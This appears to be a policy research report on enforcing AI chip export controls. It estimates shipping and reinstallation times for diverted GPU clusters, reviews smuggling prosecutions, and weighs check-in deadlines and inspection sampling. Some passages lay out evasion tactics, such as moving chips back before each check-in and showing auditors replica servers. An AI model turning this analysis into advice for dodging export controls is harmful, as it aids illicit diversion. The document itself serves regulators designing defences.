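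Newer systems come as whole racks. The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds 72 GPUs of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. It weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, or about 19 kg per GPU before packing. GIGABYTE's *DLB2-CB1 datasheet* gives the dimensions of its version as about 1.07 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres. The hold beneath a passenger cabin takes loads up to about 1.6 metres high, so a cabinet that tall can't travel upright there and needs a freighter. An eight-GPU server on its pallet can go in either kind of plane.

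The parts that compute make up less than half of the rack's weight. In a successor, the GB300 NVL72, the 72 GPUs sit in 18 trays of 29 kg each, or 522 kg altogether, according to Lenovo. The switches that connect them add 153 kg. Shipped alone, the trays would be much lighter than the full rack, at about 7 kg per GPU, but they are of little use without a matching rack, power and liquid cooling at the destination.

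The next table estimates the freight for larger numbers of chips. It assumes that a packed NVL72 rack weighs 1.6 tonnes and that a large cargo plane carries 60 to 100 tonnes, because bulky cargo can fill the floor before the plane reaches its weight limit. A 40-foot container holds about 30 server pallets in one layer, or 60 if the boxes can be stacked. It can instead hold 16 racks, which bring it close to its maximum weight.

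| Consignment | Pallets or racks | Packed weight | Freighter loads | 40-foot containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips in eight-GPU servers | 125 pallets | 24 tonnes | part of one | 3–5 |
| 10,000 chips in eight-GPU servers | 1,250 pallets | 239 tonnes | 3–4 | 21–42 |
| 100,000 chips in eight-GPU servers | 12,500 pallets | 2,388 tonnes | 24–40 | 209–417 |
| 1,000 chips in NVL72 racks | 14 racks | 22 tonnes | part of one | 1 |
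| 10,000 chips in NVL72 racks | 139 racks | 222 tonnes | 3–4 | 9 |
| 100,000 chips in NVL72 racks | 1,389 racks | 2,222 tonnes | 23–38 | 87 |

The weights understate what a complete cluster weighs. Nvidia's largest standard DGX H100 installation has 127 servers, or 1,016 GPUs, and also needs 80 network switches, management servers, storage and a lot of cable. A diverter with a prepared site could already have most of this additional equipment there.

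The two kinds of hardware weigh about the same per chip, but GIGABYTE advertises that the racks train models four times as fast as H100 systems. If the real speedup is at least half that, a planeload of racks carries at least twice the training capacity of a planeload of the older servers.

Up to 1,000 chips, volume hardly affects the transit time, since everything fits on one plane. Beyond a few thousand, the shipper needs several flights, and the last server arrives later than the first. If there are n loads and r of them leave each day, then:

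arrival of the last load = transit time + (n − 1) ÷ r

If transit takes five days and one freighter leaves each day, 10,000 chips in eight-GPU servers would all arrive in 7 or 8 days. A shipment of 100,000 chips would take 28 to 44 days, or about 11 to 15 with four freighters a day. It would also need more than 200 truckloads at each end. A large training run cannot start until its last server arrives, so a monthly check-in could hinder moving a very large cluster all at once, but would not hinder moving a small one.

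Moving the same number of chips gradually is far easier. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. If all 140,000 had travelled in eight-GPU servers, the servers would have weighed about 3,300 tonnes and filled 34 to 56 cargo planes. Over a year that is roughly one plane a week, a tiny share of the air freight that enters China.

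Individual orders are smaller still. CNAS cites a report of one smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The order comes to 300 pallets and about 57 tonnes, which a single freighter could carry. Freight capacity therefore does little to limit smuggling in orders of this size.

### The transit times used from here on

The later calculations use air transit times of 2 days for a fast move, 5 days for a typical one and 14 days for a slow one. For shipments that need several planes, they add the delay until the last load arrives. Sea freight takes two to six weeks, so it matters only for a diverter who isn't in a hurry or can't get the chips onto a plane.

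The fast figure, which a regulator should plan around, is probably right to within a day. The flight itself takes time, and trucking and cargo handling add several hours at each end, so the true minimum can't be far below one day. The typical figure could be off by a factor of two. It relies on World Bank data on airport delays from 2019 and the second quarter of 2022, and on assumptions about everything that happens before the plane leaves.

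The World Bank warns that its 2022 data come from a period of severe disruption, which would make the waits look too long. It also warns that its container records probably over-represent efficient shippers and that its tracking covers international carriers' operations but not delays at the sender's and buyer's premises. Both problems would make the waits look too short. It is unclear how far these errors cancel out.

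The World Bank's *Logistics Performance Indicators (LPI) 2.0* (Wiederer, Ulybina and Herrera Dappe, 2026) has newer data, from 2023 and 2024, that could narrow the range for particular countries. These data are unlikely to rule out long delays, because the report still finds high unpredictability at ports, transshipment hubs and inland checkpoints. The 14-day figure is little better than a guess at how long air cargo could take with such delays, and a shipment that customs officers hold could take much longer.

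## How long moved servers take to work again

Before servers moved to a new country can train a model, one crew has to take them out of their old racks and another has to install and test them. Handling time covers both jobs. It is at least about two days for a small cluster with a well-prepared crew, and probably at least three weeks for 100,000 chips.

### The building can be ready first

A large cluster needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, plus racks, storage, and switches and cables to connect the servers. An owner can install all of this before any chip arrives, and chip check-ins don't cover any of it.

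Colossus gives an idea of how much time a ready building saves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built this cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. According to NVIDIA (2024), the building and the computer took 122 days to construct, and training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. If those 19 days came at the end of the 122, a diverter with a ready building would skip the 103 days of preparation.

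Both numbers come from a supplier's press release, and the 122 days are hard to reconcile with other reporting. On 3 September 2024, Fortune (2024) described the cluster as already set up on a site that xAI had selected only in June, which leaves about three months at most. The count may have begun before xAI's choice of site became public. xAI also had unusual help from chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, according to Fortune, and from portable gas generators on the site, which Lockwood notes supplied much of the power.

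The 19 days are more useful here because they cover nearly the same work a diverter's crew would have to do after a delivery. But Nvidia doesn't say how many of the 100,000 GPUs were training on day 19. xAI could have started training on a few thousand while crews were still installing the rest.

### What has to wait for the servers

Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, the fullest public account of this stage, describes how the AI company set up 4,088 H100 GPUs in 511 servers. The cluster had more than 12,000 connections, and a single unreliable one could slow a whole training run. About a third of them linked individual GPUs to the high-speed network and could not be connected until the servers were in place. A crew could lay most of the others in advance because they ran between switches.

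About 10% of Imbue's servers failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as loose cables and broken power supplies. Engineers had to reseat fragile internal cables in about a quarter of all the servers. The cables had probably come loose when someone worked on the GPUs, and a long truck journey could plausibly loosen them too. Some faults were in parts that a diverter could prepare early. For example, the top layer of Imbue's network formed eight unconnected networks, and technicians had to rewire it.

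Updating firmware, the low-level software stored in each component, takes less time. *From the rack to ready* (Akesson and Panchasara, 2026) describes how the cloud company Crusoe sets up servers in parallel. Each server takes about 78 minutes if all its firmware needs updating and usually under 20 if it doesn't. In a deployment of 741 eight-GPU servers, 730 were set up successfully and 11 had hardware faults. These are Crusoe's figures for its own tool. With its previous tool, only about 30% of attempts succeeded, so a less practised team could spend days on this step.

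The next step is burn-in, which means running the hardware hard enough to find weak parts before starting a real job. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many training jobs on newly introduced AI chips failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation began. Imbue's test of communication between servers could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the training of a family of open language models, says that both training clusters needed burn-in and that the hardware vendors' help was indispensable. A diverter could hardly ask Dell or Nvidia for that help, so its repairs would probably take longer.

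Spare servers can make some repairs unnecessary. Imbue liked to have 10–20% more machines than a run needed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui 2025) analyzes two and a half years of GPU errors on one large system and projects that larger ones would need 5–20% extra. A diverter who wants 1,000 working chips may therefore have to move 1,100 or 1,200.

### Twitter's move out of Sacramento

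In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter (now X), tried to move its servers quickly from a data centre in Sacramento, California, to one in Portland, Oregon. A manager told him on 22 December that the move would take at least six to nine months, and Musk demanded it in 90 days, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023). Musk himself estimated two weeks, one to move the computers and one to connect them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*. Both articles draw on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk.

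Musk and a few helpers began unplugging servers on Christmas Eve. Hired workers then moved about 700 racks in three days, and Twitter's infrastructure team moved the rest in January. In total, they moved 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers, according to the company's count in Data Center Dynamics. If the last rack left by the end of January, the removal took at most 38 days, about a fifth of the shortest time the manager had given. But these articles don't say when all the servers were running again, which is the date needed to work out handling time.

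The closure immediately broke some internal systems, including one for dealing with illegal and harmful content (Data Center Dynamics). On 28 December the site failed for several hours, and tens of thousands of people lost access or couldn't use its main features (Euronews, 2022). Isaacson writes that the servers were unstable for two months. Musk later called the shutdown "quite catastrophic" because many functions turned out to depend on that one data centre (Gordon, 2023, *Elon Musk reveals the 'biggest crisis' he's faced in his 6 months*). Some of the trouble had other causes. An employee reportedly caused the February outage by deleting internal files, and Twitter blamed the March outage on an internal change.

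A diverter would suffer less from this kind of failure. Twitter had to keep a public service running on software that depended on the Sacramento servers, whereas a training job can start on freshly installed machines with no users depending on it. But the diverter's task is harder in another way, because the servers in a large training job have to work together and one bad machine can stop all of them, while web servers do much of their work independently. Twitter's move is therefore weak evidence of how soon a moved cluster can train, though it is good evidence of how fast people can empty a data centre.

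Professional moves have taken longer to prepare but gone more smoothly. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US government facility in California, moved several supercomputers to a new building in 2000. NERSC (2000) says the move took over a year of planning and months of construction, but the machines were down for less than a week. In 2015, engineers moved its Edison supercomputer, which had 30 cabinets (Berkeley Lab, 2019), from Oakland to Berkeley in a week, according to insideHPC's *Time-lapse Video* (2016).

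### Separate servers and whole racks

Most of this evidence comes from air-cooled machines. An air-cooled eight-GPU server fits in an ordinary rack, and if it fails the owner loses eight GPUs. In a rack-scale system such as the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72, the manufacturer has already wired the 72 GPUs together.

If these cabinets are shipped whole, they need much less connecting on site than separate servers do. But they are heavy, and the new building needs a compatible liquid-cooling system. Crews also have to drain the coolant before the trip, then refill the system and check it for leaks. A fault in a cabinet's shared parts can idle 72 GPUs at once.

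The most recent public account of testing such racks is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, which trained its Beam model on GB300 NVL72 racks. Reflection ran an acceptance test of two to two and a half hours on each node, and also tested whole racks. Thousands of nodes can finish their tests within a day if they run them in parallel. Whenever Reflection moved its work to a different cluster, it also checked that the new hardware gave the same training results as the old.

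Reflection doesn't say how long its racks took to go from delivery to training, and no other company seems to have published that figure for a liquid-cooled cluster built in 2025 or 2026. Rack-scale systems are probably quicker to restart in a building designed for them and much slower anywhere else, but that is a guess.

### Handling times for three cluster sizes

The estimates below cover removal, packing, installation and testing, but not the journey. They assume a ready building, a stock of spare parts and a separate crew at each end.

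| Chips moved | Eight-GPU servers or NVL72 racks | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 or 14 | 2 days | 7 days | 21 days |
| 10,000 | 1,250 or 139 | 5 days | 14 days | 42 days |
| 100,000 | 12,500 or 1,389 | 21 days | 42 days | 120 days |

For 1,000 chips, the low figure includes one day for lifting the servers and plugging them in, and one day for firmware and tests. The middle figure comes from Edison, which had almost as many cabinets as the 31 racks needed to hold 125 servers at four to a rack. The high figure includes time for faults like Imbue's and a wait for replacement parts.

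At the pace of Twitter's first three days of moving servers, a crew could remove the 313 racks that hold 10,000 chips in about a day and a half. The low figure assumes that installation is as fast as removal and that testing takes two days. The middle figure is Musk's two-week estimate, which was too optimistic for 5,200 racks but seems reasonable for 313 racks and a trained crew.

The low figure for 100,000 chips is the 19 days Colossus took plus a two-day head start for the crew emptying the old site. The middle figure is twice that, because Colossus may have been only partly running on day 19. The high figure is roughly the time it took to build all of Colossus. It applies if the diverter discovers on delivery day that the building isn't ready.

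The figures for 1,000 chips are the most reliable because they are based on published test times and a documented move of similar size. The high figures for the two larger clusters are little more than guesses.

If 1,000 chips are moved by air, they take about 4 days to work again in a fast move, 12 in a typical one and 35 in a slow one. For 100,000 chips, adding up every delay would overestimate the total time, because a crew can install the first planeloads while later ones are still in the air.

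### Going back and forth

A diverter who brings the chips back for every check-in has to move them twice per interval, so the next table doubles the move time. One column uses the low handling time and fast air freight, and the other uses the middle handling time and typical freight. The times for 10,000 chips are based on one freighter a day. The times for 100,000 chips leave out any delay to installation crews from waiting for flights, so the true times are longer.

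| Chips moved | Time lost per check-in interval, fast | Time lost per check-in interval, typical |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 days | 24 days |
| 10,000 | 18–20 days | 42–44 days |
| 100,000 | at least 46 days | at least 94 days |

Doubling the move time overstates the loss somewhat. A server needs only power and an internet connection to answer a ping, so the crew at the permitted site could skip the high-speed network and the cluster-wide tests. The interruption needn't waste much computing either, because a diverter could resume training from the last saved copy of the model after each trip, as Imbue's system did after crashes.

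Breakage adds up over repeated moves, though. If each move put 1.5% of the servers out of action, the share with hardware faults in Crusoe's deployment, then monthly check-ins, which require 24 moves a year, would cause about 30% of the servers to fail at least once a year. At Imbue's rate of 10%, about 92% would. The real shares are probably lower, because both figures treat failures as independent, and Imbue found that a few bad machines caused most of its trouble.

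Unlike a training run, a check-in can't leave out broken servers. If 1.5% of servers fail on each trip, the chance that all 125 servers in a 1,000-chip cluster still work after one trip is 15%. A diverter moving 1,250 servers would have about 19 failures per trip. These might not expose the diverter, because honest owners have broken servers too. Imbue's rule of thumb was that 3% of machines break every week, or nearly 40 out of 1,250.

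A diverter with 1,000 chips could plausibly return them for quarterly check-ins, and a skilled crew could manage monthly ones. With 10,000 chips, monthly returns would leave only 10 to 12 days of computing a month, even if every trip matched the best case. The crew would also have to plug in 10,000 high-speed network links at the diverted site each month. No documented move suggests that anyone could keep this up, but quarterly returns look possible for a diverter with plenty of money and staff.

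With 100,000 chips, a typical round trip takes more than three months. Returning the chips every six months would leave time to compute, but the diverter would have to fly more than 2,000 tonnes of equipment out and back twice a year and keep two very large data centres ready for it. Someone trying to avoid attention seems unlikely to do this.

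## Chips diverted before their first check-in

In the cases that American and Taiwanese prosecutors have brought, the servers allegedly went to China soon after the sale, before they could have passed a check-in anywhere else. No prosecutor seems to have brought a case about chips that travelled back and forth between two data centres. A check-in interval starts only when a chip passes its first check-in, so for a chip that never passes one, a daily interval is no better than a half-yearly one.

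Pings alone can't close this gap. In a paper IAPS first published in August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald point out that nobody would detect a diversion during shipping or storage, before the chips are installed and connected to a network.

### A deadline counted from export

A first check-in deadline, D, is the longest time allowed between a chip's export and its first successful check-in. It gives a due date to chips that have never been switched on. Suppose a chip leaves for the forbidden site b days after export, and the move takes m days. With a grace period of g days:

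working time before the alarm = D + g − b − m

Suppose 1,000 chips reach their official buyer by air in 5 days and then make a typical 12-day move. A 30-day deadline for the first check-in, with no grace period, leaves 13 days of work before the alarm, and a 180-day deadline leaves 163. The real figures would be slightly higher, because the 12 days include taking servers out of a rack, which boxed servers don't need. With no deadline, chips that never check in don't trigger an alarm, whatever the check-in interval.

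BIS already has most of the information it needs to set deadlines for first check-ins. Exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can read the filings. These give quantities and buyers, but BIS would also need serial numbers to set a deadline for each chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips and their owners, which could include those numbers.

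### How long honest buyers need

The deadline has to give lawful buyers enough time to get their chips running. Assuming air delivery, the middle handling times estimated earlier, and no time in storage, a buyer would need about 12 days for 1,000 chips and 47 days for 100,000. The larger buyer's first servers could check in much sooner, since a ping doesn't require a finished cluster.

Storage can add far more time. The best public evidence is Huang's testimony that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, but it isn't very good, because the range is wide and Nvidia benefits if people think unopened boxes are normal. Nobody seems to have published a distribution of storage times. If Huang is roughly right, a 30-day deadline would put many honest buyers in breach, while nearly all of them could meet a 180-day deadline. About 90 days might be a reasonable compromise, but that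 is a guess.

The deadline could be shorter without punishing honest buyers. A buyer could unpack an air-cooled server in the warehouse, plug it in long enough to answer a ping, and pack it up again. This would be tedious, and much harder with a liquid-cooled rack. The seller could also hold the chips until the buyer's building was ready.

A rule could also combine two deadlines. Any chip that hadn't answered a ping within 30 days could be physically checked, and every chip would have to answer a ping within 180 days. The check could be a visit or a request to send in a particular chip, which a buyer can do as easily from a warehouse as from a data centre.

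### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of the company, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker used a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to buy servers for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025, but they don't claim in the announcement that all of them did.

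These are allegations, but the broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager, Steven Chang, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

The dates below come from the Justice Department, EconoTimes, Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026), and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

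| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| Super Micro's 2024 financial year, which ended in June | Company-1 spends $99.7 million and becomes the 11th-largest customer |
| Late 2024 | Super Micro's compliance team audits Company-1 |
| January 2025 | Liaw offers to ship 512 B200 chips by February, ahead of export rules due on 13 May |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers go to China |
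| August 2025 | A second audit counts 2,107 servers in three warehouses |
| December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer inspects Company-1's stock |
| 17 March 2026 | Prosecutors file the indictment, which a court unseals two days later |

The servers that went to China in spring 2025 had been there for about seven months at the time of the Commerce inspection and about ten months when the charges became public. A 30-day deadline would have passed for all of them by mid-June 2025, two months before the second audit. A 180-day deadline would have passed by mid-November, about five weeks before the inspection and four months before the charges.

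The deadline would have mattered more for the earlier orders. Company-1's purchases up to June 2024 came to at most 4% of the eventual $2.5 billion. If those servers also went to China, they would have missed even a 180-day deadline by the end of December 2024, before Liaw's January offer and the spring shipments. A deadline can't bring back the first batch, but when a buyer keeps reordering, missed check-ins can expose the buyer while most of the orders are still to come.

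### Other prosecutions

Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Federal agents arrested him in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, and at that price $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 chips. Servers exported at the end of 2024 would have missed a 30-day check-in deadline about 20 months before the arrest and a 180-day deadline about 15 months before it.

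Neither country required a licence for such sales at the time. The Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A licence would be a convenient place to set a deadline for the first check-in.

*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China, or about 590 chips at eight per server. Many of Nvidia's chips and servers come from factories in Taiwan, and a check-in deadline that counted only from export from the United States would miss any server sold straight from one of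 them. The deadline should therefore count from when the chip leaves its manufacturer.

Two cases from late 2025 show a wider gap. In Florida, four people allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor to buy Nvidia chips and send them from the United States to China. The alleged scheme began in 2023 and ran for roughly two to three years before charges became public in November 2025 (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In Houston, prosecutors allege that a US warehouse disguised Nvidia goods before they left the country. The Justice Department announced that case, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025 (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026).

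A deadline counted from export probably would not have exposed either scheme, because it starts only if someone declares the export of a controlled chip. The deadline would cover these schemes only if it also applied to chips sold inside the United States. The June wording of the Chip Security Act covers only products sent abroad, and a rule for domestic buyers would affect far more honest companies.

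### What is established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Huang said had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, has not been charged. The Justice and Commerce Departments have confirmed only that they are investigating it. According to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, officials opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

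The other details come from the press. 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, says Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and quickly bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. When American officials visited its Malaysian subsidiary in September 2024, some of the chips were still in boxes. The officials suspected that chips might be going to China but had no firm proof. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* gives $2 billion as the value of chips allegedly moved into China, but this seems to confuse the chips Megaspeed bought with those it may have diverted.

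Tom's Hardware also cites a later New York Times report that the subsidiary received large shipments for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025. Nvidia has argued it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 its own review found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

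A first check-in deadline would have been useful here even if Megaspeed is innocent, because officials could have dropped their suspicion about the boxed chips they saw in September 2024 if those chips had checked in. A 30-day deadline would have required them to check in by the end of October, and a 180-day deadline by the end of March 2025. Both dates are before Commerce asked Nvidia for its records.

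Periodic check-ins would also have been useful at Megaspeed, unlike in the prosecuted cases, because the company ran data centres. They could have shown whether any installed chips were later removed, but could not have settled whether Chinese customers were using the chips remotely.

### How long the schemes went unnoticed

The next table shows the time from shipment to public charges. Officials usually know something before charges become public, so the figures are upper limits on how long a shipment went unnoticed. In Megaspeed's case, for example, officials have been investigating since 2024 without bringing charges.

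| Case | Alleged shipments | Charges or arrest | Time between | Would a first check-in deadline have warned earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, spring 2025 | April–May 2025 | March 2026 | about 10 months | Yes, by about 9 months (D = 30) or 4 months (D = 180) |
| Lui | 2023–2024 | October 2026 | at least 21 months | Yes, by at least 20 months (D = 30) or 15 months (D = 180) |
| Florida | from 2023 | November 2025 | 2–3 years for the earliest | Only if it covered chips sold in the United States |

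The difference between 30 and 180 days looks small compared with the two or three years that some of these cases took. Cases involving other hardware can be slow too. Gerut notes that Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, and the last of those exports was in March 2003.

If the chips left before anyone installed them, periodic check-ins alone would not have exposed any of the schemes in the table, whatever the interval. A deadline for the first check-in would have exposed the Super Micro and Lui shipments, unless the diverters faked a reply. A physical check could also have exposed them, but inspectors did visit Company-1.

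### Dummy servers

Auditors or officials checked Company-1 three times between late 2024 and December 2025, about as often as a half-yearly schedule would require. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor for the 2024 audit and set out non-working replica servers for both checks in 2025. The Justice Department says there were thousands of replicas, while Gerut's account of the August audit mentions hundreds. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, and new orders followed within days.

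It was plausible for Company-1 to have thousands of servers in warehouses, because honest buyers also store servers. Without a deadline, a buyer can claim indefinitely that its servers are still in storage. The defendants also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

Because a replica can look like a real chip but can't respond to a ping, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers to screen a large stock, then confirming some of the chips by switching them on and having them prove their identity cryptographically.

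Inspectors wouldn't have to switch on all 2,107 servers. If a share f of the servers are fakes and an inspector picks n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the servers are fakes, testing 5 gives a 97% chance of finding one. If a tenth are, it takes 29 to reach 95%. That is perhaps a day or two of work in a building with enough power, but a warehouse may not have it. The inspector also has to choose the boxes and stay in the room. In August 2025, according to the indictment, a Super Micro compliance worker was off site at Company-1's expense during the audit.

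This case suggests a weakness in the part of the Chip Security Act that would accept a company's attestation in place of a location check. After the August audit, compliance staff at Super Micro, an American company, could have attested in good faith that Company-1 still had the servers, even though, if the prosecutors are right, they were already in China.

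## How long frontier training runs last and how many chips they need

A diverted cluster does its most lasting harm when it finishes training a model, because whoever diverted the chips can then copy the model. The largest training runs with published lengths took about three months, on clusters of several thousand to more than 100,000 chips.

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. In the second, post-training, developers make the model usable. They usually train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and developers update its weights to favor the better attempts.

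The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published an unusually clear breakdown of a training run. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Dividing the run's GPU-hours by the number of chips gives how long it lasted.

| Phase | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | 2.4 |
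| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

Post-training has become much longer at some companies since then. *Trinity Large*, an early 2026 post by the open-model developer Arcee, mentions competitors whose RL runs last for months. Post-training is also easier to divide. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. The specialists don't need to be trained on the same cluster or at the same time, so a diverter could train them on several small batches of chips.

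### The experiments before the final run

DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and test runs, which can use far more computing than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These are rough guides because they cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

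If a 33-day final run used the same share of a programme's compute as MiniMax's did, the whole programme would keep the same cluster busy for nearly five months. At OpenAI's share, it would take more than eleven months. But a diverter wouldn't need diverted chips for the whole programme. Experiments are smaller than the final run, so it could do many of them on chips it holds lawfully. It could also copy methods that others have already tested, which is why Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

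### Calculating the length of a run

The length of a run depends on the total number of arithmetic operations it needs and on how many the cluster can do in a day:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation (the share of peak speed that goes into useful training), 10,000 of these chips deliver about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 33 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 1,650 days, or 165 days on 100,000 chips.

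| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 99 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10^25 | 331 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 9 years | 331 days | 33 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 45 years | 4.5 years | 165 days |

Two published runs suggest these assumptions are reasonable. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token). DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this rule. The formula gives 53 days on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek's pretraining took 54. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Combined with an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, this implies a utilisation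 of 35%.

Other runs use their chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on H800s and at most 20% for RL. At 15%, the 33-day run would take 77 days. In small experiments on H100s, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured 35.7% for ordinary models and 22.0% for models with 32 "experts", blocks of weights of which the model uses only a few per token. Most of the recent open models below use experts.

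The formula greatly underestimates how long Arcee's Trinity Large took to pretrain. The model has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which VentureBeat describes as roughly twice as fast as the previous generation. At that speed, the formula gives about 11 days, but pretraining took 33. Very few of the model's experts are active at once, which probably wasted some capacity, and Arcee had never attempted a run of this size.

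Adding chips also speeds up training slightly less than proportionally. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), a study on the Aurora supercomputer, went from 384 to 12,288 processors, 32 times as many, and trained about 29 times as fast. The formula also leaves out the time needed to start the job, recover from faults and save progress. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting run times, includes it. The days in the table are therefore close to the shortest a diverter could manage with chips of that speed. Chips twice as fast would halve each figure.

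### Published run lengths

Epoch AI has collected the lengths of training runs since 2010, some of which are estimated. The last column below, calculated by applying the formula in reverse, shows how many chips, at 10^15 FLOP per second and 35% utilisation, would do the same work in the same time.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 | 700 |
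| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 7,300 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 | 700 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 | 16,500 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 14,100 |
| Yi-Lightning (01.AI, China) | October 2024 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 30 | 1,700 |
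| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 129,000 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 | 700 |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, but its training run was slightly shorter because xAI had far more computing power. Falcon-180B's run took twice as long as Grok 3's and used about a hundredth of the computation. A long run can therefore mean that the developer had a small cluster and was willing to wait, and a diverter could do the same. A few hundred chips running for four to six months can train a model that needs a few times 10^24 FLOP.

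Epoch AI's estimates of how fast training runs are getting longer depend on which models it counts. Run length has grown 1.2 times a year since 2010 among notable models, and 1.4 times a year since 2020 among the largest language models. Epoch AI's highest estimate, 1.53 times a year, comes from its breakdown of the growth in training computing since 2018, in which the number of chips grew 1.69 times a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year.

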